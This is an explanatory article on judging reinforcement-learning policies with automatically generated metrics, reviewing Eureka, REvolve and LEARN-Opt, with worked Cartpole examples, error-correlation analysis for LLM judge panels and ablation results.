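# Judging reinforcement-learning policies with automatically generated metrics

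## Rewards, fitness functions and what is missing without one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number after each step. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. The trained rule it uses to choose actions is called a policy. Engineers usually change the scoring and train again, so they have to choose among several policies. A person usually supplies the measure for that choice, but some recent systems produce it themselves. A measure of policy quality produced by an automated system is called a generated metric.

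The ant, a standard test case, is a simulated four-legged robot whose task is to run forward as fast as possible. Its policy takes readings such as torso height and joint angles as input and outputs eight numbers that drive the joints. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of states and actions from one run.

During training, a reward function scores every step. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.ant*, part of a library of simulated robot tasks, contains one for a simulated ant. It multiplies a term for effort, a term for forward speed and a term for standing upright. The effort term is (4 + c)/5, where c lies between 0 and 1 and is highest when the motors barely push, so heavy motor use can lower the reward by at most a fifth. Losing balance can lower it much more, because a standing term near zero brings the whole product near zero, however fast the ant is moving.

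The fitness function, written F, measures how well a policy does what people wanted once training is over. For an ant meant to run fast, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) uses mean forward speed, which is the sum of the ant's velocity along the forward axis at every step, divided by the number of steps.

Training on F directly would be simpler, and sometimes it works. But many fitness functions only register success or failure, and an agent that starts out acting almost at random may never succeed by chance, and so never learn. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a task where a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. Policies trained only on the signal for completing the task scored 0.06, while those trained on the step-by-step reward written by the benchmark's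 designers scored 11.4 on the same measure.

Reward functions and fitness functions are both proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for the intended goal, which is what the person who set the task wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. An ant that found a way to skid along on its back, for example, would have an excellent mean forward speed. Scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended goal is called reward hacking.

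### The reward generation problem

Cardenoso and Caarls state the search for a good reward function as an optimisation:

r* = argmax F(L(r)), over all r in R

R is the set of reward functions that a system could propose. L is the learning algorithm, which takes a reward function r and returns the policy trained on it. F gives that policy a numerical score, and r* is the reward function whose policy scores highest. The search takes a lot of compute because each evaluation of F requires a complete training run.

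The idea goes back to a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to reward functions written as code. In that version, the designer can submit a policy to the fitness function F and get a score back, but need not be able to see how F works.

A system that automates the choice of reward function r still needs a learning algorithm L and a fitness function F. L is easy to supply because general-purpose learning algorithms are freely available and one can serve many tasks, but each task needs its own F. F also defines what "best" means, so the search cannot correct it. If F is subtly wrong, the search will find the best reward function for the wrong objective just as efficiently.

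### Eureka and its human-written F

Later work on automated reward design uses Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, as its baseline. Eureka gives a language model (GPT-4 in the original experiments) a short description of the task and the environment's source code, with any existing reward removed. The code contains the names of the variables that a reward function can use. The model then writes a batch of 16 reward functions in Python. Some crash, but in every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran.

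Eureka trains a policy on each working reward function and treats the two together as a candidate. It scores the candidates with F and keeps the best one. Before the next batch, it gives the language model a summary of training that lists the values of F and of each term in the winning reward at several checkpoints. The prompt also includes advice to rewrite the whole function if success rates stay near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training. The model then generates 16 variations on the winner. Ma and colleagues ran five such rounds per search and five searches per task, which produced up to 400 reward functions for each task.

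Reducing the summary to the values of F alone lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%. The language model can tell from a bare score that a reward function is poor, but not why.

Across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Using Eureka with training in stages, Ma and colleagues also trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen, which they describe as a first.

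All of this depends on a fitness function, F, that people had written beforehand. Eureka's pseudocode lists F as a required input, along with the task description and the environment code. Eureka uses F to select the best reward function in each batch and the final one, and includes it in the feedback. The published comparison with human experts is also scored with F. The 83% is therefore good evidence that the search finds rewards that raise F, but it is no evidence about whether F measures the right thing.

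For at least one of the 29 tasks, there is reason to doubt that the fitness function F measures success. The task is for two robot hands to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water is poured. A policy that held the kettle in the right place and never tipped it would get a perfect score.

Ma and colleagues compared F with people's preferences on a simulated humanoid task, where F rewards running fast. They had a person replace the automatic summary with written comments on how the humanoid moved, then showed 20 people videos of the resulting policy beside the policy that scored highest under F. The policy shaped by comments ran somewhat slower, but a large majority preferred it. Its gait was steadier and looked safer, which F did not measure.

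Writing F can also require more access to the simulator than the task seems to need. NVIDIA has retired the simulator used in the original work, and its current release of Eureka runs on the successor, Isaac Lab. There the ant's fitness is the average change in an internal variable named `potentials`, from which the code works out how far the ant has moved. Cardenoso and Caarls point out that this variable is missing from the ant's observations, and Eureka gives the language model the observation code as context. They rewrote the fitness as mean forward velocity. The observations contain a velocity, but restrictions in the environment's code made it awkward to use, so their replacement calls an internal function with the robot's position, orientation and target. Writing an F of this sort requires knowledge of the simulator's internals that a table of sensor readings does not provide.

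### When nobody can supply F

Closed code is one reason F may not be available. Cardenoso and Caarls note that a simulator's source may be proprietary, unavailable or too tangled to read, and for a robot in the physical world there is no source code to consult. Even with open code, devising and checking a measure for a specialised task often takes an expert in the field and several rounds of trial and error.

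The harder cases are those where the goal itself is hard to define. Most people who follow motor racing can recognise good sportsmanship in a driver, but few could write it as a formula over positions and speeds. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) makes the same observation about ordinary driving and cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. It adds that Eureka's need for F creates a chicken-and-egg problem, because anyone able to design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward function just as easily.

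That seems too strong as a general claim. For opening a cabinet, F is a single line that checks how far the drawer has moved, while a reward that teaches a robot arm to open it is hard to write. But the claim holds up rather well for driving, where Hazra and colleagues had to write a fitness function by hand for one of their comparisons. It has a penalty for collisions, a target band for speed, a tolerance for straying from the route, outer limits on both, and a formula for averaging the results. It looks much like a reward function and required the same sort of guesses.

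### People as the fitness function

REvolve, built by Hazra and colleagues, avoids the problem by using human judges. GPT-4 again writes the reward functions, 16 per generation. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, whereas Eureka keeps only the current best, and has GPT-4 alter one or combine parts of two. After each round of training, human evaluators watch pairs of 30 to 40 second video clips and choose the better one or declare a tie, and each choice is a preference label. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and this feedback goes into GPT-4's next prompt.

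The Elo system, best known from chess, turns the choices into fitness scores. Every policy starts at 1500. Before policy A meets policy B, the formula gives A an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

and afterwards A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) and E. A win between equals is therefore worth 16 points. A policy rated 1400 that beats one rated 1600 gains about 24. Elo ratings only have meaning relative to the other policies in the pool, so a score from one search says nothing about a score from another unless somebody compares the two sets of videos.

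Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on simulated driving, a running humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. They also ran the same evolutionary search with a hand-written F and automatic training statistics in place of the human evaluators. A new group of people then compared the best policies from both versions. The version guided by people scored higher on all three tasks, by 46 Elo points on driving and about 70 on the other two. Under the Elo formula, these modest leads correspond to winning roughly 57 to 60% of direct comparisons.

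More surprisingly, it also scored higher on the hand-written F, which the automatic version had been maximising directly. This is hard to explain by better selection alone. The evaluators' comments probably also helped the language model write better rewards, much as the training summary does in Eureka, but the experiment does not separate this effect from that of better selection. It also used only two random seeds, because training required so many resources.

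In REvolve, ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs of clips in each of seven generations, making 1,400 judgements. That is 12 to 16 hours of watching, even with both clips playing side by side. Hazra and colleagues consider this a small amount of labour, and it is small compared with collecting the data needed to train a separate model of human preferences. But the hours are spread across the search. Each generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end graphics processors, and the search then had to wait for people to judge the results. REvolve with human judges therefore cannot run as a closed loop, a design loop in which no person gives feedback between iterations. A new task would also need its own 1,400 judgements.

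### How reliable hand-made measures are

A reward written by a person may be wrong, so matching it closely may not show that a machine's reward is good. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that supports this caution. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, were asked to design a reward for a very small game. An agent moves about a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The designer chooses just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

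Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least some placements of food and water, the best policy under their reward was not a best policy for the game. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Added up over a whole run, these rewards make it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step and never eating, even though each number looks sensible alone. Like this participant, most ranked how good each situation was and gave little thought to how rewards accumulate.

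Many of the faults were also easy to miss. When food and water lay in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards were valid, compared with 47% when the two lay in opposite corners.

A second fault was overfitting, meaning that a reward suits one learning algorithm and does badly with others. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was valid at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. Designing rewards by trial and error makes overfitting more likely, and 92% of the 24 practitioners in a separate survey had designed their latest reward function that way.

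These results about rewards apply only partly to fitness functions. Designers of an F that scores whole rollouts are less likely to make the mistake of forgetting that rewards add up, but either kind of measure can be right in the easy layouts and wrong in the hard ones. The experimenters also told participants exactly what counted as success, whereas designers of F have to specify that measure themselves, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge is often hard. Their findings also affect how to interpret Eureka's 83%, because expert-written rewards may be easier to beat than one would expect.

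Newer systems have mostly improved the search for rewards and left the task metric F unchanged. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the search as a tree. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, in which the language model writes the agent's observations as well as its reward. Both take F as given, as does R2E (Chang and colleagues), which selects the ant's rewards by forward speed. LEARN-Opt (Cardenoso and Caarls) instead derives F from a written description of the robot and its task.

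## How LEARN-Opt writes its own metrics from a text description

LEARN-Opt, which Cardenoso and Caarls published in November 2025, designs reward functions without a human-written fitness function. The name stands for "LLM-based Evaluator and Analyzer for Reward functioN Optimization", where LLM means large language model. Its main loop resembles Eureka's in that it writes reward functions, trains policies with them and creates variations of the best reward function.

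Eureka requires the user to supply a fitness function and the observation code, which must be in a method with a fixed name in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab Eureka. LEARN-Opt uses neither. It writes its metrics using only the user's written description of the system, a one-line objective from the user, and the raw data it records from its own trained policies.

### The written description

Cartpole is the simplest of the five tasks in the LEARN-Opt experiments. A cart slides along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the policy pushes the cart left or right. The objective is "Balance a pole on a cart so that the pole stays upright." The system description, which is less than a page long, lists four observations by index (0 for pole position, 1 for pole velocity, 2 for cart position, 3 for cart velocity) and one action, and explains how a run starts and ends.

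Cardenoso and Caarls adapted these descriptions from the documentation of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, and added details from the source code of the simulator, Isaac Lab. LEARN-Opt's input therefore includes information from environment code, even though LEARN-Opt doesn't read that code itself. For a physical robot, an engineer who knew the sensors would have to write the description.

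The person who writes the description can also define much of the metric in it. In the Franka-cabinet task, where a robot arm opens a drawer, the description defines success as a drawer position above 0.35. The fitness function that Cardenoso and Caarls wrote by hand to check their results counts the steps on which the drawer position is at least 0.35, so a language model given this description has little left to work out. Similarly, the objective in the ant task is to run forward as fast as possible, and the description labels one of the observations as the robot's forward speed.

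These tasks are also very well known, and the language model's training data probably contains many examples of Cartpole and the ant, along with the usual ways of scoring them. A specialised industrial task with a vaguer description would be a harder test of whether LEARN-Opt can derive a metric from text.

### Writing the candidates and recording their rollouts

LEARN-Opt has three modules. The first generates reward functions, starting with a language-model agent that reads the description and maps each position in the observation and action lists to a name. The Cartpole description includes the indices, but the ant and humanoid descriptions list the quantities in order without numbers, so the agent has to count.

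An error in the map would be hard to notice, because a column with the wrong label still holds valid numbers. Such an error is easier to make with the humanoid description, which gives the length of the observation list as 36, the figure for the ant, although the items add up to the correct 75.

A second agent takes the map, the description and the objective, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. LEARN-Opt runs basic unit tests to check that each function executes and returns output of the right shape and type. If a function fails, LEARN-Opt sends the error back to the agent to fix. Cardenoso and Caarls used batches of eight and ran their main experiments on gpt-4.1-nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

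The execution module trains one policy on each reward function. It then runs each trained policy and records every observation and action. Each run becomes a table with one row per time step and one column per named quantity, so a full Cartpole run has 300 rows and five columns.

A metric can only measure what these columns contain. The ant's table includes the height of its torso but not its position on the ground, and its velocity is relative to its own body. An ant running in circles would therefore score well on average forward speed. The table also records the direction the ant faces, so a metric could correct for turning, but only if the generated code used that column.

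### Planner, coder and analyser

The evaluation module, which is the third, turns the text into metrics. It divides the work between two agents, a planner and a coder.

The planner uses the system description and the objective to reason step by step about what a good policy would do. For Cartpole, this might include keeping the pole close to vertical and the cart on the track. LEARN-Opt then adds this reasoning to the prompt and has the planner generate a set of distinct measurements, explaining how each one works and how to judge the result.

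The coder receives one proposed measurement and the map of column names, then writes an evaluation function in Python that takes recorded data and returns a value. LEARN-Opt tests the function on a sample of the rollouts and, once it is valid, runs it on the data from every candidate. If the planner proposed several measurements, the coder repeats this for each.

A large value is good for speed and bad for error, so the values alone do not determine which candidate is best. LEARN-Opt therefore prompts the coder again with the objective, the proposed metrics and the source code of the evaluation function, and asks for a ranking function that sorts the candidates from best to worst. If there are several metrics, the ranking function must also weight each one. It goes through the same kind of code check.

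An evaluation function and its ranking function together form an analyser. LEARN-Opt repeats the process, including planning, to build several analysers, which Cardenoso and Caarls call a council. They chose three analysers with one metric each after a tuning experiment in which adding more analysers made no significant difference.

Cardenoso and Caarls split the work into small steps to reduce hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false output. They think this often happens when models with short context windows or limited ability receive long, complicated tasks. The smaller steps mean that gpt-4.1-nano never has to turn a page of description into a finished ranking in one answer.

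The planner proposes metrics from text alone, and LEARN-Opt uses rollouts only when it tests and runs the code. The advantage is that the first batch of policies cannot influence the choice of metric. A person who had already watched the videos might unintentionally pick a measure that suited a policy they preferred. The disadvantage is that LEARN-Opt will not measure an odd behaviour if the planner proposed no metric for it, even if the behaviour is obvious in the data.

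### A worked example with Cartpole

Suppose the planner first proposes the mean squared angle of the pole from vertical as a metric for Cartpole. The code in this example is a sketch of what the coder might write, and the numbers further down are invented.

```python
def evaluate(run):
    angle = run["pole_position"]        # radians
    return (angle ** 2).mean()

def rank(scores):                       # one score per candidate
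    return sorted(scores, key=scores.get)    # smallest first
```

On a second pass, the planner might propose the share of time that the pole is upright, counting it as upright when it is within the description's 12° limit (about 0.209 radians).

```python
def evaluate(run):
    upright = run["pole_position"].abs() < 0.209
    return upright.mean()

def rank(scores):
    return sorted(scores, key=scores.get, reverse=True)  # largest first
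```

A third pass could produce the mean absolute angle, which is the first metric without the squaring. Three candidates might then score as follows.

| Candidate | Mean squared angle (invented) | Share of time upright (invented) | Mean absolute angle (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.97 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

Candidate 1 holds the pole almost still, about 0.02 radians from upright, 97% of the time, but in the other 3% the pole leans by about 0.6 radians (34°). With Candidate 2, the pole usually wobbles more, at about 0.05 radians, and its large leans take up 6% of the time but reach only about 0.3 radians.

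The mean squared angle ranks the candidates 2, 1, 3, because squaring makes one step at 0.6 radians count as much as four steps at 0.3. The share of time upright ranks them 1, 2, 3, because it doesn't measure how far the pole tips past the limit. The mean absolute angle also ranks them 1, 2, 3, so candidate 1 wins the vote two to one.

If the third analyser had also squared the angle, candidate 2 would have won. Both versions are reasonable readings of "stays upright", and few people writing the objective would have thought about the difference. Someone balancing a tray of glasses would probably prefer candidate 2, because a single large swing could topple them. The objective doesn't specify which formula to use, so the outcome depends on which one the planner happens to propose.

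### The vote

At the end of each iteration, every analyser in the council runs its own two functions on the new rollouts and votes for one candidate. The candidate with the most votes wins. Voting avoids combining metrics with different units, such as squared radians and percentages, and an analyser whose faulty metric returns enormous numbers still gets only one vote. But voting discards information, because a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one and second places count for nothing. Other systems combine the scores to keep more of this information.

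Cardenoso and Caarls chose a council because a language model's output varies between attempts, and a single analyser "could center on an ineffective metric". They expected a consensus of different points of view to be more robust.

A majority vote among three analysers could pick the best candidate more often than a single analyser would. Suppose each analyser has a 60% chance of picking the best of eight candidates and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. If the three err independently, at least two agree on the right candidate 65% of the time and on the same wrong one about 7% of the time. All three disagree in the remaining 29% or so of cases. Cardenoso and Caarls specify a majority vote but give no rule for breaking such a tie. If LEARN-Opt picked one of the three choices at random, the council would be right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for one analyser.

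All of that gain depends on independence. Three analysers that always make the same mistakes are right 60% of the time, exactly like one. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the general relation for a panel of K judges, each with error rate ε. The variance of the panel's error is proportional to

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. When ρ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance falls in proportion to the number of judges. When ρ is 1, the bracket equals K and cancels the 1/K, so extra judges contribute nothing. In *SLMJury*, the best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best judge alone, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

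Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same effect with nine language models from seven model families. The models had to label pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether the second follows from the first, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

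effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The average correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli found that more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

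With three voters, a correlation of 0.391 leaves about 1.7 effective votes. The correlation within LEARN-Opt's council could well be higher, because a single model writes all of its analysers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share substantially more errors when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. At a correlation of 0.6, roughly the highest between any two of Kohli's models, three voters leave 1.4 effective votes.

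These figures do not transfer directly, because the language model in LEARN-Opt writes a program and the program does the judging. Two programs with the same blind spot could still disagree on a particular batch of rollouts. But the settings work against variety. Temperature controls the randomness in a language model's choice of words, and Cardenoso and Caarls set it to 1 for writing rewards but only 0.2 for planning and coding metrics. A low temperature probably makes the code more reliable, but it also makes three passes over the same description more likely to produce versions of the same idea.

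The three metrics in the Cartpole example have this weakness because they use only the pole's angle. A policy that kept the pole vertical by rushing the cart back and forth would score well on all three. Isaac Lab's tutorial *Creating a Direct Workflow RL Environment* includes the simulator's Cartpole code, where the standard reward deducts a small amount for cart speed, so its designers cared a little about this. Cardenoso and Caarls check LEARN-Opt's Cartpole policies against the mean squared angle, which would also miss the fault.

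One remedy might be to have different models write the analysers. LEARN-Opt's modular design allows this, but Cardenoso and Caarls tried only a larger model for the whole evaluation module, not a mix of models. Kohli's result suggests that the benefit would be limited, because seven model families still produced the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

### What the code checks can catch

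LEARN-Opt tests every function that its agents write, which keeps crashes and malformed output from stopping the search. A metric that passes these tests may still measure the wrong thing, because LEARN-Opt has no correct answer to compare the output with.

Cartpole offers an easy way to go wrong. The description gives the limit on the pole's angle in degrees but does not state a unit for the pole's position, and the simulator records it in radians. A coder that took the limit literally would write this:

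```python
upright = run["pole_position"].abs() < 12
```

The code runs and returns a number between 0 and 1, as required. But the simulator ends a run when the pole passes 90°, or about 1.57 radians, so the recorded angle never comes near 12 and every candidate scores 1.0. Python's sort leaves tied items in their original order, so this analyser would vote for whichever candidate came first in the list. With the other two analysers split, as in the example, that vote would decide the winner.

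The checks would also miss a ranking function that sorts in the wrong order, which would make the analyser vote for the worst candidate every time. This is probably rare, because the coder has the objective and the evaluation code when it writes the ranking function.

A mistake in the description can do similar damage even if the agents follow it perfectly. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a run ends when the pole tips more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and all observations start within 0.05 of zero. Cardenoso and Caarls kept these figures in their description but changed the order of the observations and the maximum run length to match Isaac Lab. In Isaac Lab's code, however, a run ends at 90° or 3 metres, and the pole can start as much as 45° from vertical.

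Cardenoso and Caarls may have changed those defaults, but judging by their published scores, they seem to have kept the wide starting range. Policies trained on the standard reward had a mean squared angle of about 0.005. If the pole started within 0.05 radians of vertical, its squared angle would start at 0.0025 or less, and a competent policy should keep it from growing much.

Because of this mismatch, a planner could reason correctly from the description and still choose the worse metric. If runs really ended at 12°, every policy would spend close to 100% of its time within 12°, so a careful planner would reject that metric and measure how long each run lasted instead. In the actual simulator, the share of time within 12° separates good policies from bad ones, while a policy that let the pole swing to 80° could still last the full 300 steps.

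Comparing a generated metric with labelled examples would expose many of these faults. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a system that generates metrics for judging language-model output, includes this step. In a trial on airline customer-service tasks, it fitted its metrics to results from 25 training tasks. Its final filter removed two of the five selected metrics because they had negative coefficients, meaning that a higher score counted against the output. Its developers still stressed the need for human oversight because there were so few examples.

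LEARN-Opt has no labels to do this with. A user could supply a few, such as one rollout with the pole balanced and one with it swinging wildly, and discard any analyser that didn't rank the balanced one higher. That would catch the degree error and the reversed ranking with very little effort. It would not help much in choosing between candidates 1 and 2, because that depends on what the user wants.

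### Reusing the council

LEARN-Opt builds its council once, after the first batch of policies has run, and keeps it for the rest of the search. Building a council of three analysers with one metric each takes at least twelve prompts, two to the planner and two to the coder for each analyser. Evaluating a later batch only requires running the finished code, which Cardenoso and Caarls give as a reason for the design. Scores are also comparable between batches because the planner doesn't propose new metrics each time.

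LEARN-Opt has no step for revising its analysers, so a poor council stays in place until the search ends, and replacing it means starting another search. An engineer, by contrast, would rewrite a metric after seeing the first few policies exploit it.

After each vote, the generator receives the winning reward function's code and metric values and writes variations on it. This happens within one long conversation, so earlier winners remain available as examples. Cardenoso and Caarls ran five rounds of this refinement in each search. The generated metrics therefore affect how LEARN-Opt writes new rewards as well as which ones it keeps. If the council measures only the pole's angle, the feedback gives the generator no reason to penalise a cart that rushes back and forth, and every later round will favour a steadier pole however much the cart moves.

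## How well LEARN-Opt's metrics choose between policies

Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka, with the simulator's default rewards, and with a version of LEARN-Opt that used hand-written metrics in place of its own. They judged the final policies from all four with the same hand-written metrics.

### The experiments

The five tasks, all run in Isaac Lab, are Cartpole, the ant, the humanoid, the quadcopter and the Franka-Cabinet drawer. The humanoid has to run forward as fast as possible, and the quadcopter has to reach a fixed position and hover near it. The hand-written metric is the pole's mean squared angle for Cartpole, mean forward speed for the ant and the humanoid, average distance from the target for the quadcopter, and the share of time steps with the drawer open for Franka-Cabinet. Eureka used these metrics as its fitness function throughout each search, while LEARN-Opt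 had no access to them.

Each method ran ten searches per task with gpt-4.1-nano. Each search had five iterations of eight candidates, so each method trained about 400 policies per task.

Training also depends on a random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the policy's initial settings. Every search used the same seed. Cardenoso and Caarls then trained five policies from scratch on each search's final reward function, one with the original seed and four with new seeds. They tested each policy in 128 simulated copies of the robot with different starting conditions.

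Peak performance is the score with the original seed, and generalisation performance is the mean score over the four new seeds. An engineer who needs one good controller cares only about peak performance, because the reward function is no longer needed once the policy is trained. Generalisation performance matters to someone who wants to train more policies with the same reward function.

### Comparison with Eureka

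The table shows generalisation performance for the best of the ten final rewards and for the average of all ten.

| Task | Default reward | Eureka, best | LEARN-Opt, best | Eureka, average | LEARN-Opt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 | 3.40 | 5.02 | 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
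| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 4.46 |
| Franka-Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

LEARN-Opt's best reward beat Eureka's on three tasks and lost on two. Some of these gaps are small. On Ant, the difference of 0.25 is less than the standard deviation between seeds for either method (0.42 for LEARN-Opt and 0.37 for Eureka). Cardenoso and Caarls describe LEARN-Opt as comparable to Eureka or better, which seems fair for the best of ten searches. The averages are less favourable, with Eureka ahead on Cartpole, Quadcopter and Ant. Franka-Cabinet is the only task where LEARN-Opt leads on both the best result and the average.

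On all five tasks, the average reward from either method generalised worse than the simulator's default. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that reward design has high variance and that users should run several searches and keep the best result.

Picking the best of ten also inflates the score, because the same four-seed average is used to choose the winner and to report its result, so some of its lead will be luck. On Ant, the default reward's score had a standard deviation of 0.71 between seeds, which gives a four-seed average a standard error of about 0.36. The highest of ten such averages would typically be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Ten rewards as good as the default would therefore produce a best score of around 7.6.

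LEARN-Opt and Eureka both beat 7.6 on Ant. On Franka-Cabinet, where the default's score varied widely between seeds, the same estimate gives about 0.63, above LEARN-Opt's 0.52. This estimate is rough because the score can't exceed 1, but it suggests that LEARN-Opt's best drawer-opening reward may be no better than the default. By this stricter standard, LEARN-Opt beats the default on Cartpole and Ant, and Eureka beats it on Quadcopter and Ant.

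The comparison between the two methods doesn't have this problem, since both had ten attempts. But Eureka was weaker in these experiments than in its original form. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 and batches of 16, and their rewards matched or beat the human-written ones on all nine tasks from the older simulator, including Franka-Cabinet. With a much smaller model and batches of eight, Eureka almost never got the drawer open. The results therefore show how LEARN-Opt compares with Eureka when the model and batches are small.

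LEARN-Opt's rewards also tended to do better with the original seed than with new ones. Its best peak on Franka-Cabinet was 0.82, compared with 0.52 for generalisation. Some drop is expected, because each search keeps the best policy among those trained with the original seed. Eureka selects in the same way but often showed the opposite pattern, which surprised Cardenoso and Caarls. They list overfitting to the seed as a limitation of LEARN-Opt, but note that this overfitting doesn't make the policy worse.

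### Replacing the council with a hand-written metric

Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt again with the hand-written metrics in place of the council. This ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest, comes much closer to isolating the quality of the generated metrics than the comparison with Eureka does. LEARN-Opt and Eureka also differ in the information they give the language model and in how they ask it for new rewards.

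Peak performance is the more relevant score here because the council chose among policies trained with that seed. The next table gives the average peak over ten searches and the standard deviation between searches. For the default reward, it gives the average over the four new seeds.

| Task | Default reward | Eureka (hand-written metric) | LEARN-Opt (own metrics) | LEARN-Opt (hand-written metric) |
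|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.28 ± 2.23 | 6.27 ± 2.40 | 8.12 ± 0.42 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.14 ± 1.26 | 4.93 ± 0.67 | 5.33 ± 0.32 |
| Franka-Cabinet, share of steps open | 0.36 | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.37 |

On Ant, the hand-written metric raised the average speed by 1.85 and cut the variation between searches to less than a fifth. With ten searches on each side, the difference in speed is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences on Quadcopter and Humanoid also favour the hand-written metric, but the evidence is weaker because they are about 1.7 times their standard errors. On Cartpole, by contrast, the average reward generalised slightly worse with the hand-written metric (6.88 against 5.59, in thousandths),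 but the gap is well within the variation between searches.

In the table, LEARN-Opt is well ahead of Eureka on all four tasks when both use the same hand-written metric, so the rest of its design must be better suited to this small model. With its own metrics, it loses some of that lead on Ant and Humanoid and all of it on Quadcopter. Its rough parity with Eureka therefore seems to come from a stronger reward generator combined with weaker metrics for choosing policies.

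LEARN-Opt's large lead over Eureka on Franka-Cabinet is just as large with the hand-written metric, so it has little to do with generated metrics. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's failure there to a gap between the objective and the source code that Eureka reads. LEARN-Opt's written description explains what the drawer task involves.

The hand-written metric helped mainly by preventing bad searches. On most tasks, the best peak out of ten was nearly the same with LEARN-Opt's own metrics as with the hand-written one: 0.29 versus 0.26 on Quadcopter, 5.71 versus 5.70 on Humanoid, and 0.82 versus 0.84 on Franka-Cabinet. On Ant, the hand-written metric raised it from 8.33 to 8.77. A few failures could account for most of the gap in the averages. For example, seven Ant searches that reached about 7.8 and three that reached only 2.7 would give the same average and spread as LEARN-Opt's own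 metrics did, although other combinations would too.

This pattern makes sense if some councils choose good metrics and others choose poor ones. A council that chooses mean forward speed for the ant is in effect using the hand-written metric, so its search should do just as well. A council that chooses a poor metric keeps it for all five rounds. The reward generator alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because the same generator consistently reached about 8 when it had the right metric.

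A council could misread the quadcopter's description, which lists the "distance" to the target along three axes, although these values are offsets that can be negative. The hand-written metric correctly uses them to compute the straight-line distance to the target. Code that averaged the three numbers would rank a quadcopter far away on the negative side above one hovering at the target, and it would still pass all of LEARN-Opt's code checks.

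### What the ablation measures

The ablation uses the hand-written metric to measure how much performance LEARN-Opt loses by relying on its own metrics. A council that measured something sensible but different would therefore score lower too. For the quadcopter, "reach and hover near a fixed position" could mean getting there quickly or staying close after arriving. The hand-written metric rewards both because it averages the distance over the whole run. A council that measured only the final distance would still be following the objective, but it would sometimes rank policies differently. The ant's objective is to run as fast as possible, which leaves much less room for reasonable metrics to differ.

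The metric selects each round's winner and supplies feedback to the language model. The ablation changes both roles at once, so it can't show whether the council's main problem was choosing the wrong candidates or giving unhelpful feedback on the right ones.

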